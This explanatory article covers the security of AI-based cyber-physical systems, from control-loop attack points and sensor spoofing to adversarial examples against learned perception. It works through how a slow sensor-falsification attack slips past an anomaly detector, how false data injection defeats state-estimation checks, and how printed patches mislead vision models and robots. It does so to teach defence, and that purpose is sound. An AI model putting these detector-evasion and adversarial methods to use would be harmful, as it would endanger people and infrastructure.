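# Cybersecurity of AI-based cyber-physical systems and how it differs from securing conventional information systems

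## AI-based cyber-physical systems and the ordinary model of cybersecurity

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense a physical process and act on it. Examples include power grids, aircraft, infusion pumps, robot arms and water treatment plants. In an AI-based cyber-physical system, at least one part learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. This part might be the vision software of a self-driving car, or a program that has learned what a water plant's measurements normally look like and raises an alarm when they change. Cybersecurity, the protection of computers and their data from deliberate misuse, developed mostly around office machines and servers, which usually neither controlled physical processes nor learned from data. Physical action and learned behaviour each cause problems for its usual methods, but for different reasons. A system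 can also have just one of these features, like an old thermostat, which controls heating but has learned nothing, or a spam filter, which learns from data but controls no physical process.

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021) credits the term "cyber-physical systems" to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, who coined it in 2006 for a research programme meant to find principles common to water, transport, energy and other industries. Gill's workshop slides, *From Vision to Reality* (2008), exclude desktop computing and define each half of the term. "Cyber" covers computation, communication and control, which proceed in discrete logical steps, while "physical" covers natural and human-made systems that obey the laws of physics and run in continuous time.

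Automatic control of physical processes is much older than the term "cyber-physical system". The steam governor, which regulated an engine's speed without a computer, dates from 1788. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns used analogue circuits and mechanical parts to do what digital controllers do now. According to Lee, such systems usually have feedback, meaning that the physical process and the computation affect each other.

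Industry calls much of this equipment operational technology (OT), meaning the hardware and software that run industrial and infrastructure processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of offices and data centres. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT broadly enough to include fire control systems and electronic door locks.

### Once round the control loop

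In a simple example, a water tank overflows at 2.0 m. Customers draw water from it at a steady rate and a pump refills it. The level rises 0.05 m a minute when the pump is on and falls at the same rate when it is off. A controller holds the measured level near 1.6 m.

The tank has all the parts that Cardenas lists for cyber-physical systems: a physical process (the water), a sensor that reports its state, a controller that computes the response, and an actuator that carries it out (the pump). A supervisory computer sits above the controller and lets an operator watch the tank or change the controller's settings.

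Suppose the sensor reports once a minute, and its first report is 1.58 m. That is below 1.6 m, so the controller switches the pump on. A minute later the water is at 1.63 m, the sensor reports 1.63 m, and the controller switches the pump off. After another minute the level is back at 1.58 m. As long as everything works, the water keeps rising and falling within this five-centimetre band.

The controller relies on the sensor's reading, so it keeps the *measured* level near 1.6 m. The real level stays there only while the sensor is accurate, which is why attacks on sensors have such a large place in the field. If the pump stays on from 1.6 m, the water reaches the rim in 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 minutes, so preventing an overflow requires noticing the problem and acting on it within that time.

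### Where the learned parts sit

An engineer could write the tank's controller as a one-line rule that runs the pump if the reading is below 1.6. Much industrial automation uses rules like this, often written in ladder logic, a notation that imitates the wiring diagrams of electrical relays. The controller in this example is instead a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

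In a toy version, the controller computes a score, *a* − *b* × (measured level), and runs the pump whenever the score is above zero. At the start, *a* and *b* are arbitrary. The training program goes through old level readings, each paired with what an experienced operator did with the pump. Wherever the formula's output differs from the operator's action, the program adjusts *a* and *b* slightly to reduce the difference, and it repeats this many times. If it ends with *a* = 16 and *b* = 10, the score is zero at 1.6 m, and the controller behaves like the one-line rule even though nobody wrote 1.6 into it.

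Training sets the numbers *a* and *b*, which determine what the model does and are called its parameters, or weights. With two parameters, anyone can recover the rule by dividing 16 by 10. A more useful controller would also use the hour, recent demand and perhaps the price of electricity, and might have thousands of parameters. Models that interpret camera images have millions or billions, and no similar calculation turns them into a rule that a person could read.

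Developers normally keep some of the data out of training and test the model on it afterwards, because a model tested on its own training examples would look better than it is. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson (2020) note in *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* that in some systems the outputs flow back into the training data, so the component keeps changing after installation.

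Learned components do roughly four jobs in a control loop. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, as when a car's software finds a stop sign in a camera image. Prediction estimates what comes next, such as tomorrow's water demand or the date on which a bearing will fail. Control picks the action. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a controller that learned by trial and reward to shape the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot gas with magnetic fields. Attack detection uses an anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when measurements depart from normal behaviour.

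In industry, predictive models sit mostly near the equipment and large language models mostly in the business network, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Some modern programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that switch pumps and valves, already run lightweight trained models to detect anomalies locally. In robotics, by contrast, something close to a language model can produce the movements. *Physical AI* cites RT-2, a 2023 model trained on images, text and robot demonstrations.

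CISA counts a plant as an "AI-enabled OT system" if it has even one AI component. That rule is sensible for an inventory, but it puts a maintenance forecast that an engineer reads in the same class as a controller that runs the pump. For security, how directly the AI's output reaches an actuator matters more than whether the plant uses AI at all. Shukla and colleagues contrast a medical system that suggests a diagnosis but leaves the decision to a doctor with a self-driving car that brakes when it recognises a stop sign.

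A learned model can also affect an actuator indirectly. For example, a hand-written rule might control a pump using a learned forecast of water demand. Replacing the forecasting model with a newly trained one then changes how the pump behaves, even though the controller's code stays the same. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of systems that do part of their computing in remote data centres, gives this indirect influence as the reason to validate any learned estimator or detector before it can influence actuation.

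### The ordinary security model

Security work begins with assets, the things worth protecting. Cardenas describes a process in which the assessor identifies the assets, works out how exposed they are, and adds countermeasures until the remaining risk is acceptable. At the tank, the assets include the water supply, the pump and whatever stands on the floor below. Data are assets too, including the level readings, the operators' old records and the controller's parameters.

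Data security has three standard properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that those who need it can get it reliably and on time. All three matter to some extent for the tank. Consumption records could reveal when a factory is idle, a false reading violates integrity, and a controller that must act within eight minutes cannot use a reading that arrives ten minutes late.

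That list does not include an overflow. Lee remarks that cybersecurity, so defined, has no intrinsic connection with physical processes, and the flooded floor matters only as a consequence of a problem with data. CISA's guidance uses a separate word for such harm, *safety*, which always refers to physical harm to people or property.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Without one, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning. The tank may be safe from a stranger on the internet but vulnerable to a technician with a key to the pump room, who could cause an overflow without knowing that the controller uses machine learning. NIST's standard taxonomy (2025) sorts attacks on learned systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack occurs. Some of these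 capabilities are unfamiliar. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists control over the training set, the model and the source code, as well as query access, which only lets the attacker send inputs and see the outputs.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes into a part of the system that relies on it. A website's login form is one example, and a careful programmer treats everything that arrives through it as suspect. With a hand-written controller, the tank has two obvious boundaries, where the level reading and the operator's settings come in. The learned controller adds two more, where old records enter the training program and where a file of parameters enters the controller. An attacker could exploit either of these added boundaries months before the pump first runs.

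The remaining part of the model is a sequence. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, an exploit is a technique or program that takes advantage of it, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, is a clear example. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. One OpenSSL feature let a computer check that the other end was still responding by sending a short message and its length, and the other end returned a copy. OpenSSL didn't compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could overstate the length and get back whatever was next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The patch added the missing comparison.

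Cardenas uses the same case to show where the sequence fails for physical equipment. Major manufacturers sent out updates, but most embedded devices that monitor or control the physical world will never receive one.

### What the model takes for granted

Heartbleed fits the ordinary model so well because three assumptions hold. First, the intended behaviour was written down in the published standard for that feature, which requires a computer to silently discard any message whose stated length is too large. Second, the vulnerability was a departure from that standard, which anyone could confirm by comparing the code with the text. Third, the fix removed the vulnerability, since a program that checks the stated length no longer has that flaw.

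Lee's account of engineering models explains why the other assumptions depend on the first. When engineers design something new, they start with a model, which serves as the specification that the finished object must match. If the model allows exactly one behaviour for each input, that behaviour is the correct one, and testers can derive their tests from the model.

Many learned components are predictable, though some are not. The tank's formula always gives the same answer to the same reading, and a typical image classifier is just as consistent. Even predictable components fail this standard, because they have no specification of the correct answer separate from the parameters that produce their output. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a stop sign, which is why engineers train a model to find them. If the model then misses a sign with a sticker on it, the program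 has still carried out every calculation as its programmers intended, and a reviewer who searches the code for the error will find nothing.

The other two assumptions also weaken. Shukla and colleagues argue that the usual check, feeding in test data and seeing whether the output is expected and explainable, fails for systems built to find unexpected patterns. A manager looking at a surprising result may not be able to tell a discovery from tampering. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes vulnerabilities in AI systems as harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document than those in other computer systems. They can also be hard to mitigate, because some are inherent in the model or its training data. Developers often can't fix them by adding a missing check to the code. They can retrain the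 model, but that changes many parameters at once and may alter its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

The contrast with conventional software is not absolute. Plenty of ordinary software has no specification beyond its own code, and a thief who tricks an operator into revealing a password does not need a bug. The tank also has a written requirement, "The water stays below 2.0 m", which is as clear as the specification Heartbleed violated, and a person with a ruler can check it. But this requirement applies to the whole system and does not specify what the controller should output for each of the countless histories of readings it might receive.

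The ordinary measures also remain useful. CISA's guidance states that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. Cardenas similarly considers standard IT practice necessary but not sufficient for control systems in general. An attacker who can log in as the operator and raise the target level to 2.1 m does not need to fool the model.

### AI as target, as weapon and as guard

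"AI and cybersecurity" can refer to three different things, which are often confused. An attacker may target a system that contains a learned component. An attacker may also use AI as a tool, for instance by having a language model write the code for a break-in. Or a defender may use AI to sort alarms and spot intruders. Megas and colleagues label these "Secure", "Thwart" and "Defend", respectively. NIST has since renamed the project. Its *Cyber SI Profile*, in which SI stands for "super intelligence", keeps the same three categories, and NIST was still reviewing comments on it in November 2026.

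The subject here is AI as the target. A finding about one of the three may not apply to the others. For example, if somebody uses a language model to break into the tank's network and switch on the pump, the attack would work just as well if the one-line rule controlled the pump. AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers alone are therefore not evidence that learned controllers are weak.

The categories overlap in the case of an anomaly detector that watches the tank for signs of intrusion. It is a defender's tool, but it is also a learned component with its own training data and parameters. An attacker who expects one has a reason to defeat it first.

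## What changes when a computer controls a physical process

Even if the tank's controller uses the one-line rule again, so that no part of the system is trained on data, an attacker can still flood the floor in several ways that have no close equivalent on an office network.

### Eight places to attack

Cardenas's chapter in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British reference work, includes a diagram of a control loop that marks eight points where an attacker can interfere. The table below shows these points for the tank.

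| Attack point | What the attacker does | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Sends false readings | The sensor reports 1.5 m when the water is at 1.9 m, so the pump keeps running |
| 2. Link from sensor to controller | Delays or blocks readings | The controller keeps using an old reading of 1.58 m and leaves the pump on |
| 3. Controller | Sends wrong commands | The pump runs whatever the reading |
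| 4. Link from controller to actuator | Delays or blocks commands | The command to stop never reaches the pump |
| 5. Actuator | Makes it do something the controller did not order | The pump ignores a command to stop |
| 6. Physical process | Damages or changes it directly | Someone runs a hose into the tank |
| 7. Link between controller and supervisory computer | Delays or blocks messages | The operator cannot see the level or change the target |
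| 8. Supervisory computer | Sends harmful commands or settings | The target level becomes 2.1 m |

At points 2, 4 and 7, the attacker does not forge anything. Encryption and digital signatures stop outsiders from reading or altering a message, but they can't guarantee that it arrives. When readings stop coming, a controller may keep using the last one it received. *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* (Krotofil, 2023) shows that an attacker who blocks a signal at the right moment can do almost as much damage as one who forges it.

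Krotofil tested the effects of freezing signals in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard test case. Freezing one feed valve near its lowest usual opening for ten hours upset the plant, which then recovered in about five. When the flow sensor for the same valve was frozen at a high reading, the controller closed the valve to correct the apparent excess, and the plant shut down after about three hours. A frozen valve stays near a reasonable position because it normally moves little, whereas a frozen sensor makes the controller keep correcting an error that never goes away, which drives the valve to its limit.

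Cardenas and colleagues had earlier failed to push the same process into an unsafe state by blocking signals, and judged such attacks to have limited impact. Krotofil attributes this result to their simplified model, which had no sensor noise, so any frozen value was close to the normal one.

### Falsifying a sensor without touching a computer

An attacker at point 1 may not need to break into anything. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, and many sensors also respond to things they were not meant to measure. Cardenas gives examples of loudspeakers that disturb a drone's gyroscope and radio waves that cause a pacemaker to withhold its pacing shocks. Researchers call these transduction attacks, or out-of-band attacks when the signal is of a different kind from the quantity the sensor measures. The definition of out-of-band attacks in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal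 Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) excludes shining visible light into a camera, because cameras are designed to measure visible light.

If a laser's brightness varies in the pattern of a spoken command, a microphone in the beam produces the same electrical signal as it would for speech. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that this attack works from up to 25 metres away. Lasers can also blind optical sensors from more than 10 metres away, using cheap and portable equipment.

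Radio attacks work because every wire in a sensor is also a small antenna. In an experiment by Tu and colleagues that Krotofil describes, radio interference at a particular wavelength entered the amplifier of a temperature sensor, which converted it into a steady extra voltage. The sensor reported a temperature that was wrong but within its normal range. Filters for electrical noise did not help because a steady voltage doesn't resemble noise. Tu and colleagues warned that someone in the next room could use this method to make an infant incubator heat or cool to an unsafe temperature.

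These are researchers' demonstrations on particular devices. *SoK* classifies electromagnetic injection as requiring inside knowledge of the target, and the real-world attacks that Cardenas recounts all went through computers or radio links to them. Still, the demonstrations show that protecting the computers does not ensure that the sensor's reading is correct. Encryption is applied after the sensor produces a value, so if that value is false, encryption only protects the false value on its way to the controller.

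The remedies are often physical too. Manufacturers can add shielding and better filters, or drill a circuit board differently so that it no longer resonates at a pitch that affects the sensor. Software can help when it has several sensors to compare. *Sok: Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems* (2024) notes that sound reaches all of a device's microphones, whereas a laser usually hits only one.

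### Why protection against accidents is not enough

Hazardous industrial plants had layers of protection long before hacking was a concern. The layers Cardenas describes start with alarms, continue with automatic shutdown and relief valves, and end with dikes and evacuation plans. Power grids follow the "N-1" rule, under which the grid must keep working after losing any one of its N components. Fault-detection programs find and discard sensor readings that disagree with the rest.

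All of this generally assumes that failures are independent and unintended. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. That is good protection against corrosion, but it may be worth very little against an attacker, because someone who has the password for one sensor probably has it for the other and will use both on the day that suits them. The N-1 rule has a similar weakness. It depends on the protective equipment responding as configured when a component fails, and an attacker can change the configuration beforehand.

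Triton, malware that attackers installed in a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety controllers, separate computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses another name for the malware, explains that disabling these controllers is dangerous when combined with an attack on the process, because two supposedly independent failures then happen together. Disabling them alone does not make a healthy process misbehave. In the 2017 attack, bugs in Triton caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

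The habit of expecting accidents also slows down diagnosis. In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Staff at first blamed installation errors and reinstalled the software, as Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, recount. The real cause was a former site supervisor of the firm that had installed the equipment, who was driving around the area with a stolen radio set and posing as a pumping station. An investigator tested this by giving the real station 14 a new number, after which any message from "station 14" had to be false. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. (Cardenas gives more than 750,000 gallons, over three times as much.)

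### False data that passes the check

Fault detectors may catch a forged reading if it looks wrong, which depends on how patient and knowledgeable the attacker is.

Suppose the tank has a detector that predicts each reading from the previous one, adding 0.05 m if the pump was on and subtracting 0.05 m if it was off. It raises an alarm when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.01 m. Suddenly lowering the reading by 0.4 m would trigger the alarm at once, so the attacker instead lowers it by a further 0.005 m each minute.

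The water starts at 1.58 m with the pump on, and a minute later it is at 1.63 m. The attacker reports 1.625 m, which is 0.005 m below the prediction, so there is no alarm. The pump switches off and the water falls back to 1.58 m. The attacker now subtracts 0.010 m and reports 1.57 m. The detector predicted 1.575 m from the false 1.625 m, so the difference is again 0.005 m. It stays the same every minute because each prediction starts from a reading that already includes the earlier falsification.

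Meanwhile the controller holds the reading near 1.6 m, as it should. After 80 minutes the reading is 80 × 0.005 = 0.4 m too low, so the display shows 1.6 m while the true level has reached 2.0 m, the rim. (The water's normal rise and fall takes it over the rim a minute or two sooner.)

The detector still limits the attacker to 0.01 m a minute, so the attack takes at least 40 minutes, whereas a pump left on would fill the tank in 8 minutes. A tighter threshold would slow the attack further, but ripples and sensor noise would then cause more false alarms.

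A more sophisticated calculation on the same data could not show that the readings are false either. Customers normally draw 0.05 m of water a minute. If they drew 10 per cent more, the level would rise by 0.045 m a minute with the pump on and fall by 0.055 m with it off, which are exactly the changes the attacker reports. To distinguish the attack from higher demand, the operator needs another source of information that the attacker does not control, such as a meter on the outlet pipe.

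Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, concealed its work more directly. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the control program and the operators' screens while it raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the replay was part of this pressure attack, although it is commonly misattributed to the later, better-known attack on the centrifuges' speed. Langner worked mainly from the code, which shows what the attackers intended. The damage is much less certain because outsiders don't know how many controllers were infected.

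Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general result about readings that are false but consistent. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters. In the simplified linear model that the three authors study, the relation is

**z = Hx + e**

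Here x is the list of *n* unknown quantities describing the grid's state, usually the voltage angles at its nodes (how far the alternating voltage at each node runs ahead of or behind a reference). The list z holds the *m* meter readings, where *m* is at least *n*, and e holds the meters' errors. The matrix H, a table of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns, converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

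The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

**x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz**

W is a matrix that gives accurate meters more weight (each entry on its diagonal is 1 divided by the variance of that meter's error, and the rest are zero). ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. To look for bad readings, the centre calculates the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings z and the readings Hx̂ that the estimate implies. If the residual's length ‖z − Hx̂‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is bad.

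Now let an attacker add a list of falsifications a to the readings, with a zero for every meter left alone. The attacker chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of *n* numbers that are not all zero. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives a new estimate of x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by Hc is just c. The new residual is

**(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂**

which is the old one. If the honest readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. The attacker has shifted the estimate by exactly c.

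The smallest example is two equally accurate level sensors on the tank. H is then a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Readings of 1.61 m and 1.59 m give an estimate of 1.60 m, and each reading is 0.01 m away from it. If the attacker lowers only the first reading by 0.3 m, to 1.31 m, the estimate is 1.45 m and both readings are 0.14 m away, which is easy to spot. If the attacker lowers both readings by 0.3 m, the estimate is 1.30 m and each reading is again 0.01 m away. The check misses this attack because it measures only how much the sensors disagree.

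A real grid has many more meters, but most of their readings depend on only a few nearby quantities, so the attacker doesn't need to control them all. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error into one state variable by falsifying the readings of 10 meters.

The paper describes several obstacles to such an attack. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and an experienced operator may notice that something is wrong. The theorem therefore gives little indication of how likely such an attack is, but it does establish that a consistency check cannot catch an attacker who knows the model and controls the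 right meters.

### Old equipment, deadlines and safety certificates

A plant may be unable to install an ordinary defence even where it would work. Most industrial control equipment lasts at least 25 years, according to Cardenas, and its designers often assumed that everyone on the network could be trusted. The protocol for programming the safety controllers that Triton attacked required no authentication. Their manufacturer released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI was still warning about older versions in use nearly four years later. For equipment that nobody can update, engineers sometimes put a small device at each end of the cable to encrypt the traffic between them. This keeps out strangers on the network, but doesn't help once an attacker controls the equipment at either end.

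Every security check has to fit into the time that the control loop allows, which rules out some defences. Cardenas discusses remote attestation, in which a trusted computer checks a device's memory for changes to its software. One family of these methods takes 5 to 7 seconds, during which the device can do nothing else. That delay would be acceptable for the tank, but a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 150 to 210 metres with its computer unavailable.

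Patching has its own risks. A safety certificate applies to the system that the assessors examined, and Cardenas warns that changing the software can violate it. The owner may then have to choose between leaving a known vulnerability in place and losing certification. One power plant shut down because a computer rebooted after a patch. Even a password can do harm if it keeps a paramedic from adjusting a patient's implant in an emergency.

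Much of this is a matter of degree, since banks also run old software and postpone updates. But physical damage such as a burst vessel cannot be undone by restoring a backup, as the loss of a bank's records usually can.

### Veracity

In the incubator experiment, nobody altered the reading after the sensor produced it. The reading had integrity in the usual sense and reached the controller on time, but it was false. *Veracity, plausibility, and reputation* (Gollmann, 2012) argues that the standard security properties concern the infrastructure that carries data, which can deliver false data securely. Gollmann therefore proposes a further property, veracity, which a statement has if it is true of the thing it describes. A digital signature can prove that a tank's level sensor sent "1.6 m" and that nobody changed the message on the way, but not that the water level is actually 1.6 m.

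Gollmann and Krotofil (2016), in a chapter also titled *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, build on this by arguing that protecting the computers and networks is not enough to protect a cyber-physical system. They argue that the system should also check whether its inputs are true, and that its control algorithms should withstand some hostile interference. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) summarises their view that integrity has to cover the observations as well as the components and the communication between them.

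False input is also a problem in conventional information systems. A clerk can enter a fake invoice into an accounting system that has perfect encryption, and Gollmann's own examples of veracity checks come from network management. But physical systems depend more on veracity, because a controller acts on each reading within seconds or minutes, usually before anybody has looked at it. They also offer a better way to check veracity, because physical laws connect their readings. The level in a tank has to agree with the water that went in and out, whereas no law of nature connects one invoice to the next.

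Krotofil uses such connections to look for false readings. The method groups sensors whose measurements normally rise and fall together, then searches for one that no longer moves with its group. It relies on the attacker not knowing the groups and not being able to imitate the other signals in real time. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' theorem has the necessary knowledge, and the slow attack on the tank does not require imitating other signals. Plausibility checks therefore increase what an attacker must know and how many sensors they must control, but they do not guarantee that a plausible reading is true.

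Gollmann and Krotofil also call for a controller that can withstand some interference. Lowering the tank's target level from 1.6 m to 1.2 m would double the slow attack's duration to 160 minutes, though the tank would hold 0.4 m less water. A worker who measured the level by hand every two hours would then find the false reading before the tank overflowed.

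## Inputs crafted to mislead a learned component

A camera pointed at a stop sign with a sticker on it takes an accurate picture. The picture has integrity, and it also has veracity in Gollmann's sense, because the sign does look like that. The software that interprets the picture may still miss the sign. If someone chose the sticker to cause this error, the picture is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output.

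### The definition

Let f be the model and x an input, such as a list of *n* pixel brightnesses. The attacker looks for a list of changes d such that

**f(x + d) ≠ f(x) and ‖d‖ ≤ ε**

The output has to change, and the size of d must stay within a limit ε. The definition also assumes that f(x) was right and that the same answer is right for x + d. Nobody knows how to write that assumption as a formula for stop signs, so the definition uses ε instead, because a small enough change presumably leaves the correct answer the same.

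Researchers measure the size of a change to an input in several ways, and a result for one measure may not hold for another. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure counts how many numbers change, which is suited to describing an attacker who controls a few sensors completely. Studies of stickers usually limit the sticker's area but not what the attacker can print on it.

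*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the limited precision of digital images as a reason for using the maximum norm. These images often store brightness in 256 steps and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step.

### Ten thousand small pushes

At 1.9 m, the tank's learned controller computes a score of 16 − 10 × 1.9 = −3, so the pump stays off. To switch the pump on, an attacker has to lower the reading by more than 0.3 m, which is a large change. With only one input, a small change to the reading has a small effect on the score.

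Now take a model of the same linear kind with 10,000 inputs. Its score is w·x, each input multiplied by its weight and the products added up, and its answer depends on whether the score is positive. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the score is +1. The attacker changes every input by 0.02, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, so that every change lowers the score. The total shift is

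**10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2**

and the score falls from +1 to −1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general formula: changing each input by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, exactly reverses the score. Here that is 2 × 1 / 100, or 0.02 again.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. When the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel. With equal-sized weights, the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the shift from a crafted change. A model can therefore do well in tests with noisy pictures and still be easy to fool with crafted ones.

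Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear overall, respond almost linearly to small changes in input because designers build them from nearly linear pieces, which are easier to train. To test this, they calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel by the same amount in that direction. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 made one network misread 89.4 per cent of the images. People can see the change but can still read the digits.

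Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several others. According to an early one, adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that moving an input in the right direction produces wrong answers over long, unbroken stretches, which is evidence against pockets. A later explanation is that models rely on features that are predictive but not robust. These patterns correlate with the right answer in the training data, but a small change can remove or imitate them. If that is correct, the model has learned something true about its data that people do not use.

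### No faulty line

Unlike the Heartbleed attack, the sticker on the stop sign violates no published standard or access right. Each pixel has a valid value, and the software runs as written. There is also no faulty line of code to correct, because the weights that make the attack possible also recognise ordinary signs.

Evading a virus scanner resembles misleading a learned component more closely than Heartbleed does. Virus writers alter a file until it no longer matches the scanner's signature, and the scanner, like the learned component, runs exactly as written. But the scanner's manufacturer can add the new signature without changing how the scanner treats most other files. Retraining a model is a less precise fix and does not guarantee that a slightly different d will fail.

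Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, warn that changes made to a system's surroundings to mislead it can work across different models and even after software updates. Their survey offers this as a judgement rather than a measurement, and experiments on transferring attacks between models only partly support it.

### What the attacker has to know

A white-box attacker has the parameters and can calculate a good d directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have them, but black-box attackers vary widely in what other access they have. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker may submit pictures and instructions to a robot's model and see which movements it predicts. At the default settings, designing one patch takes 2,048 × 100 = 204,800 such queries. Someone who can run a copy of the model could make that many queries, but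 a passer-by could not.

Querying is even harder in an industrial plant, where a trial input may set off the alarm that the attacker wants to avoid. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes a black-box attacker who makes no queries and has only data gathered by eavesdropping on the plant's network.

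Alternatively, the attacker can design d on a model they own and use it against one they have never seen, which is called transfer. In the linear example, suppose a second model also has a score of +1 and weights of the same size, and 9,000 of its 10,000 weights have the same sign as in the first. Then 9,000 pushes lower its score and 1,000 raise it, for a net shift of 8,000 × 0.0002 = 1.6, and the attack still succeeds. If only 7,000 signs agree, the shift is 0.8 and the attack fails. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by noting that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

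*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies how attacks transfer between vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written task into robot movements. Each model converts an image into a list of numbers, called features. The paper compares the features of two such models and finds that a linear map from one to the other explains about 65 per cent of the variation. If there is such a map and an attack changes the part it misses by at most *e*, then an attack that moves the first model's features by a distance *r* must move the second's by at least σ*r* − *e*, where σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. The bound is useless if σ is close to zero, and a shift in features does not necessarily make the robot fail its task.

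In simulation, a patch designed on a model called OpenVLA cut one derivative model's success rate from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. The average success rate of four other derivatives, each with separate further training, fell from 97 to 43.5 per cent. When Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST, which has a different design, the robot failed 26.0 per cent of its tasks with the transferred patch and 20.8 per cent with a harmless picture in the same place. Keeping a model secret thus gives some protection if the model is unlike anything the attacker can download, but much less if it is a retrained version of a public one.

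### Printing the change, or fitting it to a plant

Everything so far also applies to a spam filter. The attack is harder on a physical system because the attacker usually can't edit the camera's output and has to put something in front of the lens. That object has to mislead the system from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, and with its colours altered by printing.

To make an attack work across many views, the attacker usually looks for a perturbation d that fools the model on average over a range of random transformations, such as tilting, shrinking and brightening. In 2018 Sitawarin and colleagues used this method to print full-size road signs that fooled a classifier processing video from a car's point of view. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drew new random views at every step of the design and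 printed speed-limit signs that fooled the sign reader of a production car. These experiments showed that such attacks can survive printing, which some researchers had doubted, but they are poor evidence about the systems on sale now.

Lighting remains a difficulty for attackers. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patches on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. A patch that did not account for the simulator's lighting had no effect on the car, while a corrected one stopped it in all three trials. They also switched off the lighting effects on the patch itself, which would not be possible with a printed patch on a real road.

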